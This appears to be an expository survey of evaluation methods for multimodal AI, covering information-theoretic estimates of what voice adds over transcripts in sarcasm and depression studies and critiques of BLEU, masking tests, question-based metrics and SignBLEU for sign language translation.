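Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Apart from sampling error, the cross-entropy can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, because any inaccuracy in the predicted probabilities raises the cross-entropy. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on mutual information, and a better classifier gives a tighter bound.

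The text classifiers were four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The audio classifiers used the part of the speech recogniser Whisper that turns sound into vectors, also in four sizes, and wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on audio without transcripts. The researchers trained each size 20 times with different settings and used the best run for each channel.

The table shows the results in bits. Yadavalli and colleagues report the last column and the ratios between audio and text. The other figures are approximations derived from those.

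| Feature | Text | Audio | Added by the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.05 at most | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Questions | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Audio carried more than ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as text did, but only 2.4 times as much about questions. Yadavalli and colleagues had expected the smaller difference for questions, because English usually marks them with word order or a question word as well as with intonation.

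The ratios can mislead. The ratio for sarcasm is high mainly because the text estimate is close to zero. The voice removed about a fifth of the total uncertainty about sarcasm and about emotion, but more than a third of the uncertainty about questions. The difference matters more than the ratio to an evaluator who wants to know how much a transcript leaves out, and the difference was larger for questions than for sarcasm.

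### From bits to percentages

Fano's inequality translates these figures into accuracy. For a feature with two values, anyone who guesses Y from X with error rate e must satisfy

H(Y | X) ≤ h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The sarcasm labels start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the text carries 0.02 bits about them, 0.98 remain. Solving h(e) = 0.98 gives a minimum error rate of about 42%, so nobody could classify more than about 58% of the clips correctly from the text. If the audio carries 0.22 bits, 0.78 remain, so the minimum error rate is 23% and at most 77% of the clips could be classified correctly.

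These ceilings are only illustrative, because the estimates of 0.02 and 0.22 bits are lower bounds. If a channel carries more information, its ceiling is higher. Castro and colleagues exceeded the text ceiling with a support vector machine, a standard classification method, trained on sentence vectors from the language model BERT. It classified 64.6% of the same 690 clips correctly from the text alone. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least 0.06 bits, three times the GPT-2 estimate.

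Overconfidence may explain the gap, because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right 65% of the time. If it always gives its answer a probability of 65%, its cross-entropy is 0.93 bits and the estimated information is 0.07 bits. If it always assigns 90% instead, its cross-entropy rises to 1.26 bits and the estimate becomes negative, although its answers are the same. With so few clips to learn from, a large language model can easily become overconfident.

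The 0.20 bits that the voice seems to add is a difference between two lower bounds, which is not itself a lower bound. If GPT-2 missed more of the information in its channel than Whisper did, the figure is too high. Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge that a larger language model might extract more information from the text. They chose the best runs by their loss on the test data, which makes both estimates somewhat optimistic.

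### Voices, characters and context

The added 0.20 bits cover everything in the recording except the words. Yadavalli and colleagues treat this as nearly all prosody because background noise and the speaker's identity should be irrelevant. But identity is relevant in MUStARD, where every clip of Dorothy from *The Golden Girls* is sarcastic, so a classifier that recognises her voice can label those clips correctly without using her tone. When Castro and colleagues gave their text classifier the speaker's identity, its F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 64.6 to 67.3.

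Castro and colleagues also tested the classifiers on speakers who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 59.6% with text and 62.6% with audio, compared with 57.3% for always choosing the more common label. Audio still did better than text, but neither beat that baseline by much. The comedies' laugh tracks could also be a clue to sarcasm. Ray, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm*, separated the voices from the canned laughter before training.

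Ray and colleagues had enlarged the collection to 1,202 clips, now called MUStARD++. In their tests, a strong pretrained language model for the text reached an F-score of 67.7, against 63.6 for basic acoustic measurements of the sound. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, got the opposite result on the same collection. After further training, the text model LLaMA 3 scored 58.3 and Qwen2-Audio scored 67.4. The two studies divided the clips differently, but changing the models seems enough to reverse which channel scores higher. Li and colleagues add that Qwen2-Audio can also pick up the words, so its higher score can't be attributed to prosody alone.

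Yadavalli and colleagues gave their classifiers single sentences and expect the surrounding conversation would make text much more informative. Experiments so far show only small gains. Adding the preceding lines raised the text score in Ray and colleagues' experiment from 67.7 to 69.2. But current models may use context badly. Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025), in *MuSaG*, gave the language model Qwen3-8B up to 15 seconds of extra speech around each sentence from German satirical television. Its F-score fell from 83.3 to 45.6, although the prompt still contained the sentence it had to classify.

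*MuSaG* also includes tests of people, which show that how much the voice adds depends heavily on the material. On 155 statements with unanimous labels, people who only read the transcript scored 86.1 and people who only listened scored 87.9, a difference of about three statements. If 86% is taken as an accuracy, Fano's inequality implies that these transcripts carry nearly 0.4 bits about sarcasm, roughly twenty times the estimate for the sitcoms. The statements averaged 23 words and came from programmes known for explicit sarcasm, so the sarcasm was often clear from the wording. A transcript-based score would lose much less here than on a short line like "I really love this place!"

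### Depression interviews

Research on depression found almost all the useful information in the words. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the severity of depression from 275 interviews that a virtual interviewer conducted with American adults. Before the interview, each participant completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on how often eight symptoms occurred in the past two weeks. The system had to predict the total score, from 0 to 24.

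Tang and colleagues measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient, which compares predictions x with true scores y:

CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_xy is the covariance, s_x² and s_y² are the variances, and x̄ and ȳ are the means. Perfect agreement gives 1, and predicting the same number for everyone gives 0. On 56 test interviews, the average results over five training runs were:

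| Input | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.746 |
| Audio | 0.002 |
| Video | 0.016 |
| Text and audio | 0.766 |
| Text, audio and video | 0.762 |

The gains from adding audio or video were no larger than the variation between training runs. When Tang and colleagues also gave the trained system each participant's transcript with another participant's audio, none of the predicted totals changed. Swapping the transcripts instead changed 81% to 82% of the totals. The training method partly explains this, because every combined model started from the finished text model and kept it fixed.

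Padding casts doubt on earlier reports that audio alone works well on these interviews. Software often adds zeros to shorter interviews so that all have the same length. A model that processes these zeros can infer the interview's length, which is related to severity in this collection. A predictor that used only the number of utterances reached a concordance of 0.141. When Tang and colleagues let their audio and video models process the padding, the models' concordances rose to about 0.2.

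Even so, the near-zero result for audio applies to a narrow set of measurements. The system received acoustic features averaged over each utterance, which largely erased details such as a rise in pitch at the end of a sentence or a tremor in the middle. The text, by contrast, went through a large pretrained sentence encoder. Tang and colleagues' comparison with earlier work includes a system that reached 0.584 from audio and video without transcripts, far more than the padding produced in their own test.

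The target also gives words an advantage, because it comes from a questionnaire on which participants described their own symptoms. They then talked about their lives in an interview with a median of 80 utterances, whereas Yadavalli and colleagues used single sentences. Of the eight symptoms, psychomotor change (unusually slow or restless movement or speech) was the least sharply related to the system's severity scale. Tang and colleagues note that a clinician would normally observe this symptom rather than hear about it from the patient. If the target had been clinicians' ratings, the voice and face might have mattered more.

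### Where the meaning lies, or what a model can extract

Tang and colleagues say they cannot settle whether the method or the data limited the contribution of audio and video. For audio, the data processing inequality partly answers the question. The transcript was made from the speech in the recording, so the recording carries at least as much information about depression as the transcript does. The gap between 0.746 and 0.002 must therefore come from the averaged measurements, which discard the words along with much of the prosody. This argument doesn't apply to video, because a silent picture of a face does not contain the words.

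The same reasoning applies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Scott and colleagues tested on all 214 of their German statements. It scored 81.7 from the transcript and 67.0 from the audio. The recordings contained every word of the transcript, so the model failed to use information that human listeners were able to use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a name to what these experiments measure. Their "V-information" is the information that a particular family of models, V, can extract:

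I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Each H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any model in the family can achieve, the first without X and the second with it. Unlike mutual information, the difference between the two can increase when someone processes the data. A speech recogniser removes the tone of voice, but its transcript may still be more useful than the recording to a model that handles text better than sound. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

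The two main studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. Yadavalli and colleagues estimated what GPT-2 and Whisper could extract from single sentences, while Tang and colleagues estimated what their network could extract from whole interviews and averaged sound. Neither study measured how much of the meaning lies in the voice. In both settings, a transcript score misses what only the voice conveys, but how much it misses depends on the material and the feature.

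Better models would tighten the estimates, and tests with human readers and listeners don't depend on any model. Another option is to record speakers saying the same words with each of two meanings, equally often. The text then carries zero bits about which meaning the speaker intended, so a weak text model can't distort the comparison. If a system identifies the intended meaning more often than chance, it must be using the sound.

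## Scoring sign language translation with the signer's hands and face hidden

Evaluators can also find out which channels a system uses by removing one and seeing how far the score falls. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) did this with six systems that translate videos of signing into text. With the signers' hands hidden, three kept at least 80% of their BLEU scores on the field's most widely used test set.

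### The task and its two main datasets

Camgoz, Hadfield and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Sign Language Translation*, defined the task. Most earlier researchers had treated signing as a series of gestures and tried to recognise them one by one. Camgoz and colleagues objected that sign languages have their own grammar and word order, so a system must translate them as it would any other language. Given the frames of a video x, it learns to produce a sentence y of U words, one word at a time:

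p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_U | y₁, …, y_{U−1}, x)

A sign language translation model predicts each word from the video and the words before it, and the earlier words alone can be a strong clue. After "and now the weather forecast for", the next word is probably "tomorrow", whatever the signer does.

The same paper introduced Phoenix-2014T, a set of 8,257 clips of nine interpreters signing weather forecasts live on the German television channel Phoenix. Each clip comes with a German sentence and with glosses, written labels for the individual signs. The German sentences are transcripts of the presenter's speech, made with a speech recogniser and corrected by hand, rather than translations of the signing, as Koller (2017) explains on the dataset's web page. *Improving Sign Language Translation with Monolingual Data by Sign Back-Translation* (2021) introduced the other common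 dataset, CSL-Daily, which contains 20,654 laboratory recordings of ten people signing sentences about daily life in Chinese Sign Language.

Camgoz and colleagues scored their systems with BLEU and ROUGE because translation researchers commonly used them. They reported BLEU for runs of up to one, two, three and four words, and the four-word version, BLEU-4, became the main score. They also warned that a sentence has many equally valid translations, which no existing metric could take into account.

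Later researchers mostly kept using the metric without repeating the warning. *LLMs are Good Sign Language Translators* (2024) adopts BLEU and ROUGE "following previous works", and *RVLF* (2025) describes BLEU as reflecting how well a translation preserves the original meaning. According to *A Sacred Bird Called the Phoenix* (Czehmann, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Phoenix-2014T, researchers have used the dataset and its predecessors in more than 300 experiments.

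One of the 2018 outputs shows how little a serious error can lower a BLEU score. The reference was "and now the weather forecast for tomorrow, Saturday the second of April", but the best video system gave the date as "the seventeenth of April". In German, counting the full stop as a word, the output shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, 8 of its 10 word pairs, 6 of its 9 three-word runs and 5 of its 8 four-word runs. Its BLEU-4 score is therefore about 74 out of 100, while the system averaged 18 on the whole test set. Camgoz and colleagues found that wrong dates, places and numbers were the most common errors.

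### What remains when the signing is hidden

Five of the six systems that Ranum and colleagues tested are gloss-free, which means that they learn directly from videos and sentences. The sixth, SingleStream, also learned from glosses. The researchers took SingleStream's weights from its developers and those of the gloss-free systems from a benchmark project that had re-evaluated all five under the same conditions. They altered only the test videos, in three ways:

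- They covered the hands, the face or both in every frame, using a program that traces the outline of each body part.
- They put the frames of each video in random order.
- They replaced the visual information with random noise. For the gloss-free systems, they overwrote the vectors that the system computes from the video, and for SingleStream they overwrote the pixels.

CiCo, SignCL and GFSLT-VLP kept 81%, 83% and 80% of their BLEU-4 scores on Phoenix-2014T with both hands covered. Covering the face lowered scores more on that dataset, leaving the six systems with 53% to 68%. On CSL-Daily, they kept 63% to 86% with the face covered. When Ranum and colleagues covered both the hands and the face on Phoenix-2014T, the five gloss-free systems still scored about 7.3 points, roughly a third of their normal scores. The normal scores of all six systems differ by at most 2.5 points.

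Something in the masked videos still helped the systems. If they had ignored the video and produced typical forecasts, noise would hardly have affected them, but it reduced every system to 1.2 points or less. Ranum and colleagues go too far in describing the 7.3 points as what a model scores "while reading none of the signing", because the masks leave the arms and shoulders visible, and a mask that follows the outline of a hand can reveal its shape. When the researchers used rectangular masks instead, the systems lost roughly another ten percentage points of their normal scores, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

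The face also carries words. Signers often silently form a spoken word with their lips, which linguists call mouthing. Czehmann and colleagues mention German signs for February and August that have the same handshape and movement and differ only in the mouthing. When the hands are hidden, a system may therefore get part of the sentence from the mouth, which would be a legitimate but incomplete use of the signing.

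The comparison between 7.3 and 2.5 points needs similar care. The experiment shows that a gain of one or two points could come from better guessing, so the gain alone is no evidence that a system understands signing better. It does not show that the leading systems lead because of the points they get from masked videos, since those points would not affect the ranking if every system got the same number. Sampling error also calls for caution, because the 95% confidence interval for each system's score on Phoenix-2014T extends about two points in either direction.

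### Function words and familiar sentences

German sentences contain many function words, such as articles and prepositions, that often have no separate sign. In the Phoenix-2014T test set, the German text contains 1,155 prepositions and similar words, while the glosses contain 57. To measure how much of the BLEU score comes from such words, Ranum and colleagues gave each matching run of n words one unit of credit and divided it equally among the words. For example, if "im Süden" ("in the south") matches the reference, "im" and "Süden" each get half a unit for the pair. Averaged over the six systems, function words accounted for 37% of the score on each dataset.

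Function words are easy to guess because there are so few of them. Ten function words account for 76% of function-word occurrences in the Phoenix-2014T test sentences, whereas the ten most frequent content words account for only 19% of content-word occurrences. When noise replaced the video, the systems still produced 69% as many correct function words as they had with the video, but only 7% to 16% as many correct content words.

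Ranum and colleagues calculate that function words are worth about 8 BLEU points on Phoenix-2014T, which they see as a way to gain points without understanding. Their noise experiment suggests a smaller effect. Under noise, the systems kept most of their function words but scored almost nothing, because BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four words and a correct "in the" adds little to the score without the right words around it. Function words also make up about a third of the German test text, so a 37% share isn't out of proportion. And a preposition can express something the signer did convey, for instance by where they placed two signs in space.

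There is stronger evidence that BLEU overrates sentences that resemble the training data. For each test sentence, Ranum and colleagues found the most similar training sentence and rated the similarity from 0 to 100. In Phoenix-2014T, 31 test sentences appear word for word in the training data. The systems averaged 52.5 BLEU on these and 21.4 on the rest. On the tenth of the test set that least resembles the training data, they reached only 12% of their overall score.

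Part of this difference is probably genuine, since a system may understand familiar signing better, and the copied sentences are also unusually short. But BLEU cannot distinguish understanding from recall of a stock phrase, so familiarity adds construct-irrelevant variance to the scores.

Familiar signers raise scores too. Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, retrained three gloss-free systems nine times on Phoenix-2014T, each time testing them on a signer who did not appear in the training data. The average BLEU-4 scores fell sharply:

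| System | Usual test set | Unseen signers |
|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.4 | 10.5 |
| GASLT | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 4.2 |

SignCL scored best on the usual test set and worst on unseen signers. Smaller training sets explain some of the drop in some of the nine runs, but not in the two where the training set was larger than usual and GFSLT-VLP still scored only 9.2 and 14.0. Repeated sentences explain little of the drop, because only about 1% to 3% of the test sentences in each run also occurred in training. Repeated sentences are a bigger problem in CSL-Daily, where several people sign the same sentence, so the usual split can put one person's version in the training data and another's in the test set.

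### Paraphrases, invented content and learned metrics

Yazdani and colleagues ran their paraphrasing experiment on Phoenix-2014T. BLEU fell by more than half for all four systems, while BLEURT rose, most clearly for SEM-SLT (from 0.484 to 0.537). Adding ten paraphrases of each clip's original reference sentence as extra references reduced BLEU's dependence on wording but did not remove it.

The automatic judges also gave the paraphrases higher scores. Averaged over four language models, the GEMBA score of SEM-SLT rose from 62.9 to 68.0 out of 100. The paraphrasing model never saw the videos, so it could not correct a misread sign. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that the judges give higher scores to text in the style of a language model.

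Sign language translation systems often hallucinate, writing fluent sentences with invented content. In *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025), systems hallucinated more the less they relied on the video. Yazdani and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 70B to sort each system's 642 outputs by the severity of their hallucinations. It found full hallucinations in 24 outputs from TwoStream-SLT, which uses glosses, and in 59 to 177 outputs from each of the three gloss-free systems. All the metrics gave lower scores to worse hallucinations, but Yazdani and colleagues suspect that BLEURT and the automatic judges are too lenient when an error is subtle and the sentence reads well. In one example, the reference was a forecast of night frost in the southern half of the country, but the system's output was a forecast of partly severe frost in the south. GEMBA gave this output a score of 75 and gave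 a paraphrase of the same mistake 85.

The ranking also depended on the metric. SEM-SLT ranked above SpaMo on BLEU but below it on BLEURT and according to the judges. Yazdani and colleagues had no human ratings that could show which order was right.

### Testing a translation with questions

Language teachers often check comprehension by asking what happened, to whom and when, and accept any wording that contains the answer. Ranum and colleagues turned this into a metric. A single language model, Qwen2.5-32B, carries out every step:

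1. **Content units.** The model lists the pieces of information in the reference, such as people, actions, quantities, times, places and negations. From "es kommen dann ein paar Wolkenfelder" ("then a few cloud fields come"), it extracts "come", "a few" and "cloud fields".
2. **Questions.** It writes questions about each unit, for instance "How many cloud fields come?"
3. **Wrong answers.** It adds four plausible but incorrect options to the correct "a few", here "many", "several", "one" and "no". A sixth option is always "not mentioned".
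4. **Quality gates.** The model must answer correctly when it sees the reference. It must fail when it sees no text at all, which removes questions that general knowledge can answer. A last check removes questions for which the reference supports more than one option.
5. **Scoring.** The model receives the system's translation, without the reference, and answers the questions that passed.

The score of a translation is the share of correct answers:

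QA = (number of questions answered correctly) / (number of questions)

Suppose a system translates the example as "later many cloud fields will arrive". A reader could still answer the questions about what comes and what the clouds do, but not the one about how many. With one question per unit, the translation scores 2/3. On Phoenix-2014T, about 5,900 of 10,000 candidate questions passed the gates, or roughly nine per reference sentence. The questions that passed cover 89% of the content words in the references.

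Ranum and colleagues first tested the metric on ordinary written language, starting with several human versions of the same sentence. A good metric should give all the versions similar scores and give unrelated sentences much lower ones. On one collection, BLEU averaged 16.5 points higher for paraphrases than for unrelated sentences but varied by 7.7 points among the paraphrases, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio for the question score was 12.5. On a second collection, the ratios were 3.1 for BLEU and 23.0 for the question score.

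A second test used film subtitles in six languages, with human ratings of how closely two lines match in meaning. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.28 for BLEU and 0.55 for the question score. The third test used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, some of which differ in meaning because two names or phrases are swapped. A true paraphrase outscored a pair with altered meaning 61% of the time with BLEU and 83% with the question score. The altered English sentences still scored 55.7% on average because most of the questions about them had the same answers, so a translation can get one crucial fact backwards and lose only a few points.

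The metric also agreed with human rankings of text translation systems at least as well as BLEU did in nearly all the competitions from 2011 to 2024, though the difference was usually within the margin of error. To make the comparison more like sign language translation, Ranum and colleagues included only systems with BLEU scores of 30 or less.

None of these tests compares the scores with signers' judgements of sign language translations. In the closest check, one person answered 50 questions from the outputs of sign language systems and chose the same option as the language model 46 times. In the other four cases, the person chose "not mentioned" while the model picked an answer, so the metric's scores may be slightly too high.

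### A larger gap in nearly the same order

The table shows how the six systems scored on both metrics when Ranum and colleagues ran them.

| System | Phoenix-2014T: BLEU-4 | Phoenix-2014T: questions | CSL-Daily: BLEU-4 | CSL-Daily: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream (uses glosses) | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2% | 12.0 | 27.1% |
| Fla-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0% | 16.9 | 41.2% |
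| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 21.2% |
| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5% | 10.9 | 22.7% |
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6% | 7.0 | 11.6% |

On Phoenix-2014T, SingleStream answered 9.3 percentage points more questions correctly than the next system, although its BLEU score was just below CiCo's. The five gloss-free systems' question scores were too close to tell the systems apart. Years of small BLEU gains may therefore have done little to increase how much content these systems convey.

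The two metrics nevertheless ranked the systems similarly. They gave the same order on CSL-Daily. On Phoenix-2014T, five of the six systems moved by at most one place, while Fla-LLM rose from sixth to third. Ranum and colleagues explain that a system that conveys more content also tends to reproduce more of the reference's words. Kendall's τ between the two orders on Phoenix-2014T is only 0.47, but small shifts can lower it considerably in such a short list. Three of the four reversed pairs involve Fla-LLM, and most of the differences are within the margin of error.

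BLEU sometimes reflects SingleStream's advantage. SingleStream leads by more than 11 points on CSL-Daily, and its published score on Phoenix-2014T, 27.6, is also the highest of the five available. Reproduction matters as much as the choice of metric here. C2RL's developers reported 26.8 on Phoenix-2014T and 21.6 on CSL-Daily, but the weights that Ranum and colleagues tested produced only 21.2 and 7.0.

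The new metric is more informative when part of the video is missing. The table gives the share of each system's normal question score that remained.

| Change to the video | Phoenix-2014T | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Hands covered | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face covered | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Frames shuffled | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Replaced by noise | 8–15% | 1–6% |

The same six designs relied heavily on the signer's hands in CSL-Daily but much less in Phoenix-2014T. Ranum and colleagues infer that a dataset largely determines which parts of the signing a system learns to use. They suspect that the weather forecasts in Phoenix-2014T are so predictable that a system needs only a few clues to translate them.

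Mouthing may be another reason. With both the hands and the face covered, the question scores on Phoenix-2014T fell to between 16% and 35% of normal, far lower than with either covered alone. This would be expected if the hands and the mouth conveyed much of the same content, so that each could partly replace the other. A high score with the hands hidden would then not mean that the system had guessed. Masking the mouth and the upper face separately could help to settle this, since the upper face carries grammatical signals such as raised eyebrows but no mouthing.

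### SLU-2K

*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar test with a fixed set of 2,350 questions, 1,373 from Phoenix-2014T and 977 from CSL-Daily. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote each question from a reference sentence, with one correct answer and four wrong ones. If DeepSeek could answer the question without seeing the sentence, it wrote harder wrong answers, and the researchers discarded the question if it could still answer. They kept a question only if a second model, GPT-5.1, also failed without the sentence and DeepSeek answered correctly with it. Twenty people reviewed more than a fifth of the questions and rated their quality at an average of 4.80 out of 5 for Phoenix-2014T and 4.69 for CSL-Daily.

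To score a system, DeepSeek answers the questions from the system's translation. On Phoenix-2014T, MMSTL and SpaMo had similar BLEU-4 scores, 25.7 and 24.3, but differed more clearly in the share of questions answered correctly, 75.2% and 68.5%. BLEU points and percentage points are different units, so the larger difference alone doesn't prove that questions are the better measure. The breakdown by topic is more useful. On questions about numbers, such as temperatures, MMSTL scored 77.6% and SpaMo 66.8%. On CSL-Daily, DeepSeek answered 56.7% of all questions correctly from MMSTL's translations, but only 25.3% of those about numbers.

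Testa and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models without special training in sign language, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. Their translations led to correct answers on only 5.5% to 7.4% of the questions. The paper calls this chance level, but random guessing among five options would give 20%. The scores are lower because the filters kept only questions that DeepSeek had answered wrongly without the sentence, and the same model later did the scoring. Given a translation with no useful information, it tends to repeat its wrong choice. A score of 20% on this test is therefore better than such a translation would be likely to get, and systems' scores should not be compared with the usual guessing rate.

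### Information missing from the reference

Both sets of questions come from the reference sentences, so they can't test anything those sentences leave out. On Phoenix-2014T this is a serious limit, because the references record what the presenter said, and the interpreter had to condense it under time pressure. Czehmann and colleagues asked a deaf signer to compare the glosses with the German text in 307 training examples. In 31.6% of them, the text contained information missing from the glosses, and in 4.2% the glosses contained information missing from the text. Another 10.7% had lexical errors, such as "seven" for "minus seven". These figures describe the glosses, not the videos, so some of the missing information may have been visible on the interpreter's face.

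The same signer translated the test videos into German without seeing the glosses or the references. On the 462 clips that the signer translated with high confidence, the translations scored 14.8 BLEU against the official references, while four automatic systems scored between 17.3 and 30.3. The best system also had a higher BLEURT score than the signer, 0.626 compared with 0.573. When Czehmann and colleagues used the signer's translations as references instead, the best system's BLEU score fell from 30.3 to 13.4. The signer was fluent but had not grown up with German Sign Language, and a single translator can make mistakes. Still, a metric that places a competent human translator below all four systems mostly measures similarity to the presenter's German.

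Scoring with questions avoids the penalty for different wording, but it still penalizes faithful translations for lacking what the interpreter left out. If the presenter mentions the Baltic coast and the interpreter doesn't, a question about the place counts against anyone who translates the signing faithfully, while a system that has learned where storms usually occur might guess the answer. Scoring the signer's translations with the question metric would show how many points a faithful translation loses this way.

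A missing detail is harder to detect when the reference omits it too. Suppose the interpreter's face shows that the rain will be heavy, but the reference says only "rain". Questions written from the reference won't cover how heavy the rain is, so a system that doesn't use the face loses no points. Metrics such as SignBLEU avoid this problem by comparing annotations of the hands and face, but those annotations are scarce. Question-based tests could also cover such details if signers wrote the questions after watching the videos.

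## Metrics built for the hands, face and body

Some metrics assess the signing itself, from video or from labels for several parts of the body. They can assess a facial signal only if their labels or measurements include the face.

### What a row of glosses leaves out

Signers convey much of their grammar with non-manual signals, which are meaningful movements of the face, mouth, head and upper body. Kim, Huerta-Enochian and colleagues (2024) explain in *SignBLEU* that these signals often work like adjectives or adverbs, and that eyebrow and head movements help form negative sentences and questions with words such as "who" or "why". Facial expressions also mark the boundaries between signs, according to a thesis by Tarigopula (2025). Mouthing can distinguish words, as with the German signs for February and August.

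The two hands can also express different things at once. In Kim and colleagues' annotated American Sign Language version of "John will read the book", one hand holds the sign for "book" while the other points to a place.

A plain row of glosses lists signs one after another, so it can't show what happens at the same time. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (Müller, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Swiss German Sign Language, in which "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching" becomes KINDER FREUEN WARUM FERIEN NÄHER-KOMMEN ("children rejoice why holidays approaching"). The gloss shows the order of the signs but not the signer's face or use of space.

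Some collections have more detailed glosses than others. The glosses in Phoenix-2014T, the dataset of weather forecasts, cover the hands and mouthing but no other non-manual signals. Müller and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on translation with glosses and found that all used this dataset. Eight did not adequately discuss what glosses leave out, though the reviewers acknowledge that this judgement is partly subjective. Deaf people don't normally read or write glosses, so a system that produces them needs a further step before its output is useful.

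Another problem is that scoring glosses as ordinary words can inflate BLEU scores. BLEU software usually separates punctuation from words before it counts matches. Some glosses in the Public DGS Corpus, a collection of German Sign Language, contain symbols such as $ or an asterisk, which the software turns into separate "words" that match easily. This raised the score for one output from 10.18 to 25.61. Müller and colleagues add that nobody had validated BLEU for glosses.

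### A repair in Japanese Sign Language

Wang and Bono (2026), in another paper titled *Beyond BLEU*, studied a conversation in which mouth movements seem to determine the meaning. Two deaf adults from Gunma, in Japan, are looking for the sign for "anime" (animated films). Linguists call such a passage a repair sequence because the participants fix a problem in the conversation while it is going on.

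The repair took seven attempts, which included regional signs, similar-looking signs and fingerspelling. The first attempt paired a regional sign for comics with the mouthing "ma-n-ga". According to Wang and Bono, the last attempt solved the problem by pairing the same sign with the mouthing "a-ni-me".

Wang and Bono measured how far the mouth opened and how much the right hand moved, then correlated the first attempt with the seventh, using the 30 frames on either side of a chosen moment in each. The correlation was 0.34 for the hand and −0.17 for the mouth. They conclude that the hand repeated much the same movement while the mouth did something new. Mouth activity peaked 7.11 seconds into the clip, soon before the other person's behaviour changed, but Wang and Bono note that this timing does not prove a causal link.

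The measurements support the conclusion only weakly. A correlation of 0.34 means the two hand movements share about 12% of their variation. Wang and Bono attribute the low figure to jitter in a repeated movement, but the amount of movement doesn't show which sign a hand is making. A correlation near zero for the mouth could come from a different word or from the same word mouthed a fraction of a second later. Correlating two instances of the same mouthing would have shown what value to expect when the words match.

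Wang and Bono's list of the attempts also conflicts with their description. The list shows "a-ni-me" already in the second attempt, so the new mouthing was not enough on its own. It also assigns the first three attempts to one person and the last four to the other. If that is right, the correlations compare two different people.

Wang and Bono predict that current systems would translate both attempts as "manga", because the hands move much more than the mouth. They tested this only indirectly, by running the translation system GFSLT-VLP on the clips and examining its internal representations. When they added the surrounding conversation, the representation of the seventh attempt stayed 75% similar, compared with 18% for the first. These figures measure the effect of context, not whether the system can distinguish anime from manga. Wang and Bono report no translations, so they have no example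 of BLEU rewarding the mistake.

One sequence can show that a distinction may depend on the mouth, and Wang and Bono say they set out to establish only that. It can't show how much a benchmark misses, because that depends on how often such cases occur. If one in 100 questions about a test set depends on mouthing, a system that never uses the mouth loses only one percentage point. The score would barely reflect the system's complete failure to use mouthing, though that failure would rarely matter in that material.

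The usual datasets are a poor source for the true frequency. *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2024) explains that their makers cut continuous narratives into isolated clips. The interpreters in Phoenix-2014T also have no conversation partner who could misunderstand them. Wang and Bono propose new test sets with annotated repairs, and pairs of items that differ only in a non-manual signal.

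### Counting simultaneous signals with SignBLEU

Kim and colleagues adapted BLEU to score systems that translate text into labels for several channels. Their metric, SignBLEU, needs annotations with a start and end time for every signal. It arranges them in a grid:

1. Each row is a channel, such as the hands, the mouth or the eyebrows.
2. A new column begins whenever any signal starts or ends, so nothing changes within a column.
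3. Each cell holds the label of the current signal or stays empty. A signal can continue through several columns.

Here is an invented reference for "Do you like anime?", which borrows the ambiguous sign from the Japanese conversation:

| Channel | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | YOU | COMIC | LIKE |
| Mouth | | a-ni-me | |
| Eyebrows | raised | (continues) | (continues) |

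SignBLEU counts two kinds of n-grams. Temporal grams run along a row. The grid has five of length one, because the raised eyebrows count only once, and two of length two: YOU–COMIC and COMIC–LIKE. Channel grams combine signals in the same column, and the grid has five pairs: YOU with raised eyebrows, LIKE with raised eyebrows, and the three possible pairs in the middle column.

For each kind and length, SignBLEU calculates a clipped precision p as BLEU does, and combines the results:

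SignBLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ(time) + Σ wₘ log pₘ(channels))

The brevity penalty BP compares the number of signals in the output and the reference. Now suppose one system gets everything right but mouths "ma-n-ga", and another leaves the eyebrows neutral, which turns the question into a statement. With n-grams of up to two signals and equal weights, they score as follows:

| Output | Single signals | Pairs in time | Pairs across channels | BP | SignBLEU |
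|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mouthing | 4/5 | 2/2 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Neutral eyebrows | 4/4 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Ordinary BLEU on the hand glosses, with the same maximum length, gives both outputs a perfect score of 1. SignBLEU gives both lower scores, but these don't measure which mistake would confuse a viewer more. The second output loses points only through the brevity penalty, because precision does not count missing signals. The grid also discards duration, so a brief frown and a long one can look the same.

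### SignBLEU against human ratings

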